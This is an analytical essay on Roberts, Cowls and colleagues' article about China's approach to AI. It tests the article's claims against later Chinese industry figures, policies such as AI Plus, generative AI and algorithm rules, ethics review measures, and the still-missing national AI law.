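# "The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence" by Roberts, Cowls and Others (2021): Its Argument and How Well It Has Held Up

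## What the article set out to do

Huw Roberts, Josh Cowls, Jessica Morley, Mariarosaria Taddeo, Vincent Wang and Luciano Floridi wrote the journal article *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (2020) to explain why the Chinese government is pursuing AI and what ethical limits it might accept. They built their account around the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council (China's cabinet) issued in July 2017 with the aim of making China the world's centre of AI innovation by 2030. When they finished the article in May 2020, China had no binding rules written specifically for AI, so a reader in late 2026 can check many of their statements about the country's direction as forecasts.

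Roberts and colleagues begin with March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. More than 280 million people in China watched live, and two government insiders called the match a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese AI. The Chinese government was already interested in AI. The State Council's "Internet Plus" guidelines of 2015 called for investment in AI industries, the industrial strategy Made in China 2025 covered AI as part of high-tech manufacturing, and the five-year plan of March 2016 listed it among six critical areas for emerging industries. Roberts and colleagues argue that these documents treated AI as one of many technologies that could serve other goals. They read the 2017 plan as the first national strategy focused on AI itself.

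### Authors and dates

Five of the six authors worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Wang was in the University of Oxford's computer science department. Cowls, Taddeo and Floridi also had posts at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Roberts, the lead author, was then a master's student at the Oxford Internet Institute, whose profile *Huw Roberts* dates his MSc from October 2018 to August 2020. He also holds a degree in Chinese philosophy from Peking University's Yenching Academy, according to the Grand Union DTP, a doctoral training partnership, and he later began a doctorate under Floridi and Taddeo. Those two senior authors' background is in digital ethics, not the study of China. About four of the article's fourteen pages of text deal with ethics, and the moral judgements there are firm.

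*AI & Society* received the manuscript on 21 September 2019, accepted it on 17 May 2020 and published it online on 17 June 2020. Bibliographies list the article as Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021) because the print issue came out in March 2021, but its evidence stops in spring 2020, and on many topics in summer 2019. The authors consulted most of their web sources between March and August 2019, then added a smaller batch in spring 2020, largely on social credit, the courts and the military. They consulted the most recent source, a policy paper on Chinese military AI, on 15 May 2020, two days before the journal accepted the article.

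The cut-off matters because almost all of the article's evidence on AI policy dates from 2017 to early 2020. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls those years the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy, with ambitious goals, heavy investment and minimal regulation. The article's description of China as having many plans but few rules was accurate at the time. It is harder to say whether the authors saw this as a phase or as a lasting trait of the Chinese system.

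An earlier version, dated 1 September 2019, appeared on SSRN, an online archive for social-science papers. Its subtitle, which the blog post *AI in China, policy and regulation* (2019) reproduced that November, was "an Analysis of Policy and Regulation". The journal version added the word "Ethics", although the 2019 abstract had already listed the ethical debates around China's use of AI among the paper's topics. The abstract also changed slightly in the same direction. In 2019 Roberts and colleagues offered a "more comprehensive" understanding of Chinese policy, and in the journal version this became "more comprehensive and critical". In November 2021 they reprinted the article as chapter 5 of *Ethics, Governance, and Policies in Artificial Intelligence*, a Springer volume that Floridi edited.

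Exaly, a site that counts citations, ranks the article tenth in *AI & Society* with 181. The list is undated, though it includes papers from 2023, so it gives at best a rough idea of how widely others have used the article. Roberts has continued to write about the subject, most recently in a handbook chapter, Roberts, Ibrahim and Zhu's *Tensions and contradictions in China's approach to AI governance* (2026).

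### Starting from policy

Earlier reports had mostly focused on whether China had the technical capacity to meet its goals, or on a single field such as security or jobs. Roberts and colleagues chose what they call a "policy-first approach", asking where the Chinese government sees an opportunity in AI, what it hopes to gain and which risks it recognises. They avoided starting from the technology because a list of capabilities soon goes out of date, and because it does little to explain why a government wants a strong AI sector decades from now. The first reason has held up, since an inventory of Chinese AI from 2019 would have included a lot about facial recognition and very little about the chatbots that Chinese regulators later had to deal with.

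The article uses the 2017 plan as its "organisational skeleton" and takes three areas from it: international competition, economic development and social governance, a broad heading that covers public services, the courts, policing and the conduct of citizens. For each area, it quotes the plan and then adds history, official speeches, press reports and academic work. The military section, for example, traces the plan's language of "leapfrog" advances in military capability to a late-1990s policy, under which China would seek "trump-card" weapons against a stronger enemy's weak points instead of matching its spending. On this reading, the plan's military passages continue an old policy with a new technology. For ethics, the article focuses on privacy and medicine because they are two of the most mature areas of debate, and it does not present them as covering the whole subject.

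The article is desk research, based mainly on journalism, think-tank reports and scholarship in English, with a handful of documents in Chinese. The authors conducted no interviews or surveys and gathered no spending data of their own.

The method is limited because a government plan contains what the government was willing to announce, so an analysis organised around it will tend to find the motives that officials chose to advertise. Roberts and colleagues warn against reading the plan in isolation, but its headings still determine most of what they cover. A footnote also restricts "Chinese" in the title to the approach of the national government. A year later, *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report by the Berlin think tank MERICS, found that local governments, companies, academics and the public also shape AI ethics in China, and that the process is not entirely top-down.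 Roberts and colleagues do discuss such actors, including the technology company Tencent and a Beijing research academy, so they cover more than their definition of "Chinese" suggests.

### The thesis

Roberts, Cowls and others argue that the Chinese government is aware of AI's potential benefits, practical risks and ethical problems. They say the direction of Chinese strategy will depend on how these interact, and on how far the government's own interests outweigh ethical concerns.

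Stated this generally, the thesis fits almost any outcome, so it is hard to fault and nearly impossible to test. Roberts and colleagues are more definite when they apply it. On privacy, they hold that the strength of protection depends more on what the government decides to collect than on any legal limit. On autonomous weapons, they suspect that China's support for restrictions is partly propaganda. On gene editing, they think that international competition may lead Beijing to relax its position. In these cases they rely on a stronger thesis than the one they state, namely that when an ethical concern conflicts with something the state wants, the state gets its way. This version is more useful to examine because later events could show it to be wrong.

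The article does not fully explore the possibility that a government may write strict rules for AI companies because those rules serve its own interests, in which case ethics and state interest are not opposed. Roberts and his colleagues come close to this point when they observe that the Chinese government reprimands technology companies over personal data while collecting masses of it itself.

### Understanding first, judging second

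The article closes by arguing that observers should first understand China's needs, ambitions and ethical concerns from a Chinese perspective as well as a Western one, and then evaluate these by standards the authors consider universal, above all human rights.

Roberts and colleagues first argue for pooling patients' health data in terms that might persuade somebody in China. The argument rests on the "duty of easy rescue", the principle that people ought to help others when doing so poses little threat to themselves. They then reject it because they hold that sacrificing individual rights for social welfare is unethical, however people in China may see it.

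If universal rights settle the verdict, looking at a policy from China's perspective can explain it but cannot change the judgment on it. Roberts, Cowls and their co-authors also claim more than they need. They describe the "nature and scope of human rights" as universally accepted, yet they expect Chinese AI principles to give more weight to social responsibility and community and less to individual rights, which is a disagreement about scope. To judge Chinese policy, they need only believe that rights bind everyone, not that everyone agrees on them.

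The first step is still useful because it guards against judging on false facts. Roberts, Cowls and their co-authors use it to correct Western commentators who had supposed that Chinese people care little about privacy. They also argue for putting the individual first. If a system leans too far towards the individual, they say, people can correct it by consenting to give something up, whereas a system that leans towards society overrides rights too easily and is hard to put right afterwards. This has some force as practical advice, but it is a weaker reply to someone who ranks the community higher, because it already assumes that individual consent is what makes a correction legitimate. In a footnote, they cite a 1999 essay by J. Chan on Confucianism and human rights as an example of arguing for universality from within a culture. That approach is more promising, but they do not pursue it.

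A universal standard applies to Western governments too. Marianna Ganapini (2021), in *The Chinese Approach to AI*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, welcomed the article but asked for a careful comparison with the Global North, because it was unclear whether the problems it described were absent there. The article makes little such comparison, mainly noting that EU data protection law also has a poorly defined "public interest" exemption. Five days before Ganapini's summary, largely the same team that wrote the article had posted a longer comparison, *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021), which set the aims of the two powers side by side.

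### Plans, standards and laws

Chinese official documents differ greatly in legal force, and much of what follows depends on these differences. The table lists the documents from least to most binding on companies.

| Type of document | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, outline or guideline | State Council, ministries, Communist Party bodies | Sets goals and tasks, mainly for officials | The 2017 plan |
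| Principles | Expert committees, research bodies, companies | States values, carries no penalties | Governance principles of June 2019 |
| Voluntary national standard | National standards bodies | Not binding, but regulators may use it to judge whether a company complies with the law | Personal Information Security Specification of 2018 |
| Departmental rules | Ministries and regulators, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees the internet and its content | Binding, but below laws | Rules on recommendation algorithms |
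| Law | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Binding, and above all the others | Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 |

A high-ranking body can issue documents that are not legally binding. The State Council can issue binding administrative regulations, which rank above departmental rules and below laws, but its 2017 plan is not one of them. The 2018 standard also lacks legal force, yet Roberts and colleagues report that Baidu and Alipay both had to overhaul their data policies for failing to comply with its "spirit". Principles are weaker than standards. The ones in the table, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) made available in English, came from an expert committee that the science ministry had set up three months earlier. In 2021, MERICS still saw a large gap between such broad principles and the standards, laws and regulation that would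 put them into practice.

Roberts, Cowls and their co-authors use the word "legislation" for documents from several of these levels. Their section "AI legislation in China" covers the Internet Plus guidelines, Made in China 2025, the five-year plan and the 2017 plan, none of which is a law. They call the 2017 plan the first national "legislative effort" to treat AI as a unified strategy, and describe a 2014 State Council outline on social credit as "further legislation". They show that they know the difference when they stress that the 2018 privacy standard is voluntary and so not really comparable with the EU's data protection regulation, but in the next paragraph they again write of "China's privacy legislation". A study of Chinese AI regulation published by CIRSD, an international affairs think tank, uses a stricter test. It leaves out national policy documents that stimulate the AI industry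 instead of regulating it, which would exclude the 2017 plan.

Loosely calling the plan legislation does little harm to the authors' account of how it works, because they describe it as a "wish list" rather than a central directive. It does more harm to their discussion of the future. The plan called for initial ethical norms by 2020 and for these to be codified in law by 2025, so a reader who already counts the plan as legislation will find it hard to see how far China still had to go in 2020. The distinction also matters for the authors' forecast that privacy protections against government intrusion were unlikely to be "codified" in the near future. A law that bound government agencies would refute that forecast, at least on paper, but another voluntary standard would not.

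## The 2017 plan as a "wish list" for companies and local governments

The State Council divided the 2017 plan into three steps, each with a deadline, a general aim and a target for the core AI industry. The official measure of this core industry excludes the wider industries that use AI. Roberts and colleagues summarise the steps as follows.

| Deadline | General aim | Core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
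| 2020 | Keep pace with the other major powers | Over 150 billion yuan ($21 billion) |
| 2025 | A major breakthrough in basic theory, with some applications leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan ($58 billion) |
| 2030 | Become the world's centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan ($147 billion) |

Alongside these targets, the plan set a separate timetable for ethical norms and laws. It also set a much larger target of 10 trillion yuan by 2030 for AI-related industries, according to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*.

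The targets for 2025 and 2030 imply growth of 20% to 22% a year. The first target, for 2020, required much faster growth. An estimate in Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) valued the industry at 15.2 billion yuan in 2017, so it would have had to grow tenfold in three years.

### How the plan was supposed to work

Roberts and colleagues took the phrase "wish list" from Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese technology policy, who used it in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018). Sheehan contrasted AI with high-speed rail, where central officials planned the network and state-owned enterprises largely built it. He expected private companies to do most of the work in AI, so the central government could do little more than list what it wanted and reward those who supplied it. In English translation, the plan has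 530 words of headline objectives and a 6,704-word list of tasks, which include maritime robots, parcel sorting and smart fisheries.

According to the article, the State Council's endorsement of AI makes it less risky for local officials to back AI projects. They also have a motive to do so, because provincial leaders serve short terms and win promotion on economic performance. Companies then pick the items in the plan that suit them and look for a local government to partner with, and local governments can choose among companies. Roberts and colleagues show how strong the incentive is with the example of Tianjin, which set up a $5 billion AI fund around the time the plan came out. Sheehan gives smaller examples. A branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund.

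The government endorsed a few large companies as AI national champions and gave each a field to lead: autonomous driving for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba and computer vision for medical diagnosis for Tencent. In return for working on the state's aims, a champion received preference in bidding for contracts, easier access to finance and sometimes protection of its market share. Roberts and colleagues did not expect this to stifle competition the way earlier schemes had, because the companies were already successful and all of them were working on smart cities, even though that was Alibaba's field. Sheehan thought the title mostly recognised companies that already led the industry.

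The claim that AI projects help local officials win promotion is the weakest part of this account. The studies that Roberts and colleagues cite are about economic performance in general, and Sheehan notes that the Communist Party does not publish its criteria for judging officials. The claim is a reasonable inference, but nobody has shown it directly. The Tianjin fund is also poor evidence of the plan's influence, because the city announced it at about the same time as the plan and may have decided on it earlier.

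Floridi, who co-wrote the article, raises a different doubt in a later study with Hine, *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* (2022). They used software to compare local AI plans with the three-year action plan that the industry ministry issued to carry out the first step, and found 418 substantial matches. Many were stock phrases, but Shenzhen and the Nansha district had copied a whole section on healthcare research, and Guangzhou and Hubei had copied one on industrial ecosystems. Hine and Floridi suggest that some local plans may be "a box-ticking exercise" to show loyalty to the Party. This copying makes the number of local plans a bad measure of local commitment. Spending would be a better one, since a government can copy the wording and still spend the money.

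Roberts and colleagues also warned about waste. They argued that nobody effectively reviews local spending and that local politicians expect the central government to bail them out when projects fail. Their example was the ports that eastern provinces built for prestige, which led to overcapacity. Sheehan expected AI to produce tens of billions of dollars of waste and corruption, and believed that central leaders knew and accepted this. The warning has held up well. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 includes measures to stop local officials from wasting capital on ill-considered data centres, as Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explained in DigiChina's *Forum*. The plan also calls for a national network that would send computing work to underused centres. These measures are good evidence of overbuilding, but they don't show who bears the losses.

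### What the 1.2 trillion yuan counts

In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and above the 2030 target. In 2024 the industry was already at over 900 billion yuan, well above the 2025 target, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025).

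Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) cites a breakdown of the industry from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Applications made up 55% of the total, infrastructure 38%, and models and frameworks 7%. Models and frameworks grew fastest, by 189%, but from a small base. The published shares and growth rates imply that infrastructure accounted for about half of the industry's growth in 2025.

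The measure is meant to exclude industries that merely use AI, so the large share for applications is awkward. Without applications, the total would be about 540 billion yuan, which still exceeds the 2025 target but is only about half the 2030 target. It therefore seems fairly clear that China has met the 2025 target, but whether it has already met the 2030 target depends on which applications officials count.

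They have drawn the line between core and related industries in different places. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another institute under the same ministry, put the revenue of the "AI core sector" at 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*), about four times the minister's figure for the same year. CCID probably counted some of what the 2017 plan called related industries.

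Local figures are also hard to reconcile. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the city's industry at over 550 billion yuan, or about 46% of the national total. The Beijing government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) gives the same figure as the capital's target for 2026. Together, the two cities would leave little for Guangdong, the home of Shenzhen's hardware industry, unless the national total grows quickly or the city governments count more generously than the ministry.

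Chinese statisticians are aware of the problem. In *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, Zhu, Geng, who works at the research institute of the National Bureau of Statistics, and He write of an "urgent need" to settle what the statistics should cover. Their trial definition includes chip manufacturing, industrial robots and drones, but they postpone counting the wider use of AI in other industries until better data exist. When they applied the definition to one unnamed region, revenue grew by 11.6% in 2024, about half the national rate that officials reported, and profits fell by 2.1%. One region is not enough to correct the national figure, but the result suggests that a stricter count could show slower growth.

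CAICT has only recently led the drafting of standards that define the AI sector and what counts as an AI company. The State Council set its 2017 targets without such standards, so the target and the result may not measure the same thing. Growth from an early estimate of 15.2 billion yuan in 2017 to over 900 billion in 2024 would be almost sixtyfold, and a change in what people were counting probably explains part of it.

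### How much the plan contributed

The Chinese AI industry clearly grew a great deal, though nobody can say exactly how much. It is harder to establish whether the plan caused the growth, because there is no way to observe how the industry would have done without it. CCID's industry outlook *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026) offers a rough comparison. It quotes a market research estimate of 18.7% growth for AI worldwide in 2025, about half the official Chinese rate. But the two figures use different definitions, and even a real gap could come from China's large manufacturing base or its engineers.

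Sheehan returned to the question in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* (2025), conceding that officials sometimes take credit for what was happening anyway. But based on his conversations with entrepreneurs, investors and students in China at the time, he believes the 2017 plan had a real effect, with a surge of start-ups and a larger research base. He says the best start-ups usually tried to avoid government money and the paperwork that came with it, and he thinks the plan worked mainly by persuading private investors that AI was a safe bet. Roberts and colleagues put more weight on subsidies, contracts and official finance, so they may have described the process correctly but overrated the role of government money.

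The timing is another reason not to give the plan much credit for the recent boom. Sheehan thinks that documents of this kind have their largest effect within about two years of release, which would be by about 2019 for the 2017 plan. Private investment in Chinese AI companies peaked at roughly $25 billion in 2021 and fell to $8.6 billion in 2024, but the official figure rose by 40% in 2025. The plan may still have helped indirectly, through the researchers who trained in the years after 2017. Sheehan now suspects that China's technology boom of the 2010s was as much a product of the wider economic boom as a cause of it.

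The champions' record is mixed. CCID credits the rapid growth of 2025 partly to generative models, and names DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba was a champion, but its assigned field was smart cities. A Hangzhou hedge fund founded DeepSeek only in 2023. According to Sheehan, the government fully embraced companies of this kind only after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, so in this case the state followed the market. This is consistent with Roberts and colleagues' claim that the scheme left room for others, but it shows that the official choice of companies and fields in 2017 was a poor guide to who would lead in language models.

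### From building an industry to spreading its use

In August 2025 the central government issued a loose successor to the 2017 plan, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. Its main targets are for adoption, with smart devices and AI agents expected to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 across six fields, including science, industry, consumption and governance. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* reports that the draft of the current five-year plan made AI Plus a top national priority and mentioned AI 52 times, compared with 11 in its predecessor.

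The "wish list" reading fits this policy too. The State Council tells regions to adapt it to local conditions, encourages trial and error, and promises better ways of sharing investment risk. The Carnegie Endowment traces the approach to the 2015 Internet Plus campaign and says Chinese leaders regard it as proven. Roberts and colleagues identified a way of making policy that outlasted the plan they studied, and this is probably the most durable part of their economic analysis.

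This approach may work less well the second time. Sheehan argues that the earlier campaigns depended on plenty of money and on investors who trusted the government's lead. Government revenue has fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, largely because local governments earn less from selling land. Investors also remember the harsh and erratic policies of 2018 to 2023, which *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) treats as one phase in a cycle of growth and control that it follows from 2017 onwards. Building AI into a factory's processes is also much harder than putting a restaurant on a payment app was.

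Each of these points has a reply. The richest cities, where most AI companies are, have suffered least. Private money may return now that the government has made its support clear. Some useful measures cost little, such as giving companies easier access to data, and the policy gives officials political cover for experiments that might fail. Sheehan sets out both cases and leans towards the pessimistic one. MERICS observes that local governments are joining in even though they are short of money, as the article's account of their incentives would predict.

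The new targets are also harder to check than the old ones. Sheehan asked several people, some with a background in Chinese law or policy, what the 70% and 90% refer to, and got different answers. The 2017 targets at least had a unit, even if officials had not settled what to count. MERICS suggests looking at productivity per worker in each industry, which would test both policies better than revenue or adoption.

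### Jobs and inequality

Roberts and colleagues expected AI to bring both large gains and disruption. They cited forecasts that it could raise China's GDP by up to 26% by 2030 and employment by 12% over two decades. But they wrote that automation might also displace a fifth of manufacturing jobs by 2030, "equating to 100 million workers". They considered China's efforts to limit the disruption inadequate, and concluded that AI was likely to deepen inequality and might reduce support for the government.

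The figure of 100 million needs correcting, because if it were a fifth of manufacturing jobs, China would have 500 million manufacturing workers, more than half of its labour force. The article's source, *Is China Ready for Intelligent Automation?*, a page by the Washington think tank CSIS, combines the two numbers in one sentence but also describes the 100 million as 12% of the total labour force, which is the only reading that works arithmetically. These workers would have to find new work, but they would not necessarily remain unemployed.

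Roberts and colleagues repeat reports that robots had replaced 200,000 workers in the southern city of Dongguan, a figure that also looks too high. CSIS gives other estimates of 71,000 to 86,000, and adds that some of those workers lost their jobs because factories moved inland, where wages are lower. CSIS also quotes a forecast from the consultancy PwC that industry will lose 59 million jobs to automation between 2017 and 2037 but gain 63 million, with a net loss only in agriculture.

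The forecast runs to 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong, but official concern has grown. AI Plus is the highest-level Chinese document in which Sheehan has seen the risk of unemployment addressed directly. He links the change to protests by Wuhan taxi drivers against Baidu's driverless cars, and to rumours that the state planning agency had commissioned a major study. The passage is short and unclear. In the machine translation Sheehan quotes, officials should assess the risks AI poses to employment, but in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they should use AI to assess employment risks. In both versions, the State Council wants to steer innovation towards areas that create jobs but sets no target for doing so.

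China's shrinking population may soften the effect on jobs. CSIS cites an official projection that the labour force will fall from 911 million in 2016 to about 700 million by 2050, and MERICS lists replacing missing workers as one use China could find for robots at home. Roberts and colleagues cited the end of labour force growth to explain why the government wanted AI, but they left it out of their forecast for jobs. A smaller labour force would not help everyone, since a laid-off 50-year-old gains little from a shortage of young engineers. The prediction of greater inequality could therefore come true even if total employment holds up.

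The 2020 article treated inequality mainly as a side effect that the government was failing to manage. In a later comparison of China with the European Union, in a version dated January 2022, Roberts and colleagues treat a fairer distribution as one of the government's stated aims. They still describe innovation as the main aim of Chinese policy, but they add a newer emphasis on "common prosperity", Xi Jinping's slogan for narrowing the gap between rich and poor, which they contrast with the EU's focus on fundamental rights. AI Plus continues in this direction by promising that all people will share in the benefits. Such statements are evidence of what the government wants to be seen doing, but income data would be needed to judge whether it succeeds.

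### International competition and military AI

Roberts and colleagues present rivalry with the United States as a driving force behind Chinese policy, especially in the military. But when Hine and Floridi compared the two countries, they found that only one of the Chinese national documents they examined mentions America, a white paper on technical standards that does so eight times. The full report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentions China 205 times. These counts can understate the rivalry, because the 2017 plan describes AI as a focus of international competition without naming a rival, and armed forces do not publish their most sensitive plans. Still, the public Chinese documents are mostly about industry and innovation, which fits the article's economic reading better than its military one.

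Roberts and colleagues noted that China supported a ban on using autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them, and that its definition covered only fully autonomous weapons. China could therefore have kept such weapons as a deterrent and built less autonomous ones freely. Roberts and colleagues granted that many people in China sincerely feared an arms race, but these gaps added to their suspicion of propaganda, and in their conclusion they called efforts to counteract the trend "largely hollow". They also made the much stronger claim that China had the most aggressive military AI strategy of any major power, but cited only one source for it.

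China's later conduct only partly supports the charge that its statements on military AI were hollow. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action", but China declined. A government that wanted only good publicity could easily have signed, so the refusal suggests that Beijing took even loose commitments seriously enough to avoid them. Two months later, in Lima, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a real statement of principle, but it included no means of verification and did not limit the development of other autonomous weapons, the gap that Roberts and colleagues had pointed out.

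## From ethics principles to binding rules

The 2017 plan aimed to make China a world leader in setting ethical norms for AI as well as in building it. Roberts and colleagues thought the work on norms began slowly and picked up in 2019. That June, an expert committee under the science ministry published eight governance principles. They cover the common well-being of humanity, human rights, privacy, fairness, transparency, responsibility, collaboration and agility in dealing with new risks.

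Other bodies also wrote principles. The national standards administration set out three in a white paper: AI should benefit human welfare, somebody must be accountable for developing and using it, and companies should keep proper records of data and accept oversight but may protect their intellectual property. Roberts and colleagues present the white paper after the June 2019 principles, although the translation they cite dates from 2018. In its Beijing AI Principles, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research body of leading companies and Beijing universities, called for doing good for humanity, using AI "properly" and preparing for future threats. Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, wanted AI to be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable.

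Roberts and colleagues concluded that these efforts were "at a fledgling stage" because they consisted mostly of high-level principles and lacked implementation. This was a fair judgement of the ethics documents and remained so for some time. In September 2021 the same expert committee published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The norms are more detailed than the principles, but the committee still offered them as guidance.

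The plan set deadlines of 2020 for initial norms and regulations, 2025 for ethical standards in law, and 2030 for upgrading both laws and standards. China met the first deadline in a modest way, with its 2019 principles and two internet regulations from late that year that included some duties concerning AI. Whether it met the second depends on what counts as law.

### The rules since 2021

Chinese regulators have written most of their binding AI rules for particular uses of the technology. The table lists the main national ones.

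| Subject and date | Who issued it | Main requirements | Legal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, in force March 2022 | CAC, industry ministry, police ministry, market regulator | Promote approved content, let users switch recommendations off, protect workers whose shifts an algorithm sets, register influential algorithms | Departmental rules |
| Deep synthesis (AI-made media), in force January 2023 | CAC, industry ministry, police ministry | Watermark AI-made content, label it visibly if it could mislead, review prompts and outputs | Departmental rules |
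| Generative AI, final version July 2023 | CAC, state planning agency and five other bodies | Meet the earlier duties on algorithms and AI-made media, including registration | Departmental rules ("interim") |
| Content labels, adopted March 2025, in force that September | CAC with other regulators | Add a visible label and a hidden tag in the file's metadata | Regulators' measures, below laws |
| AI provisions in the Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | The legislature | Recognise AI's role in security and call for its safe and ethical use | Law |
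| Ethics review, March 2026 | Industry ministry and nine other bodies | Set up ethics committees and review risky projects | Joint ministry document ("trial") |

Some of these duties are very vague, such as the requirement that providers of recommendation algorithms "actively transmit positive energy", which the Carnegie Endowment considers unenforceable for that reason. But the same rules led platforms to add a switch for turning recommendations off.

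The algorithm registry has mattered more. It covers algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and companies must file within ten working days of starting a service. The CAC publishes only a short description of each algorithm but privately asks for much more, including a list of the datasets behind it. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, describes how regulators changed the registry in 2023 without changing its legal text. They began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, so filing came to work more like licensing. Under the tests in a draft standard of October 2023, each training dataset had to contain less than 4% objectionable content, and over 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. It also limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse to answer. Companies filed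 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

The generative AI rules also show that companies and scholars can push back against regulators. In the draft of April 2023, the CAC demanded "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard no developer could meet. Chinese academics held roundtables and proposed changes, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the CAC softened the text by July. The state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), was the second of seven bodies to sign the final version, after the CAC. In China the order of signatures signals influence, so this suggests that economic concerns had become more important.

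### How ethics review works

The 2026 ethics review measures respond most directly to the complaint that China had principles without implementation. They build on measures for all sciences that ten bodies led by the science ministry issued in September 2023. The 2023 measures already required an ethics committee wherever AI research touched on sensitive areas. The armed forces' science commission was one of the ten bodies but did not sign the 2026 measures, whose signatories include the CAC, the NDRC and the central bank.

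The 2026 measures apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies that do such work must set up a committee with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. If they have no suitable committee, they can hire an outside service centre.

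The head of a project applies to the committee with a plan that covers the algorithms, data sources, tests and intended users. The application also includes a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a written commitment to research ethics. At least five members meet to consider whether the project benefits people enough to justify its risks, whether its data and design are fair, and whether users can control the system and step in. They also look at transparency, record-keeping and privacy. Within 30 days they approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal, but the appeal goes back to the same committee. After approval, the committee normally checks the project at least once a year, and it can suspend or stop the work.

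Two members can handle low-risk projects under a simpler procedure. Three kinds of project need a second check by outside experts, according to the list that Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives in translation:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion, social mobilisation or "social consciousness"
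- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

A provincial authority or central ministry appoints the experts, who also have 30 days. The committee then bases its decision on their opinion and checks the project at least every six months.

Geopolitechs, a blog on technology policy, likens this to government approval, but most projects would never reach a government body. The blog also writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm, but the articles it translates don't include this requirement. They let a project skip the expert check if it already goes through registration or approval under the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and that process covers ethics. Many of the systems that could sway public opinion may therefore stay under the CAC's existing process.

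The system has other weak points. A committee judges the projects of the organisation that pays for it, although that organisation must ensure the committee's independence. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, points out in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* that the measures create no penalties of their own and rely on existing laws. The measures also probably rank a step below departmental rules, because the ministries issued them as a joint document and departmental rules normally take the form of a ministerial order. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "trial guideline".

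Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the industry ministry began a pilot programme for ethics review in May 2026, in the provinces that host national zones for AI innovation. Officials are to refine provincial rules, help organisations set up committees and turn their experience into technical standards. China now has a procedure for putting its principles into practice, which it lacked in 2020, but it is too early to know whether committees will reject any projects their employers want to pursue.

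### The missing AI law

In early November 2026 China still had no comprehensive AI law. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, promised to speed up "foundational" and comprehensive AI legislation, as Caixin reported the next day. The justice minister had made a similar promise earlier in the year. On 6 November the legislature's standing committee adopted several laws, but none of those listed in People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) concerns AI.

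Scholars have written drafts in the meantime. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) translates a draft by a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Zhejiang University published another in October 2026. Shenzhen's legislators acted earlier, with an AI industry promotion regulation (2022) that has a chapter on governance but binds only that city. The national legislature has also started to address AI in other laws. In August 2026, it reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

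China seems to have missed the plan's 2025 deadline for putting ethical standards for AI into law. The Cybersecurity Law gained provisions on the ethical use of AI two months before the deadline, which a generous reader could count as meeting it, but they are so general that SESEC reads them as a call for a more specific mechanism. The detailed standards came in March 2026, in a document that ranks well below a law. Roberts and colleagues reported the timetable without predicting whether China would keep to it, so the outcome doesn't count for or against them.

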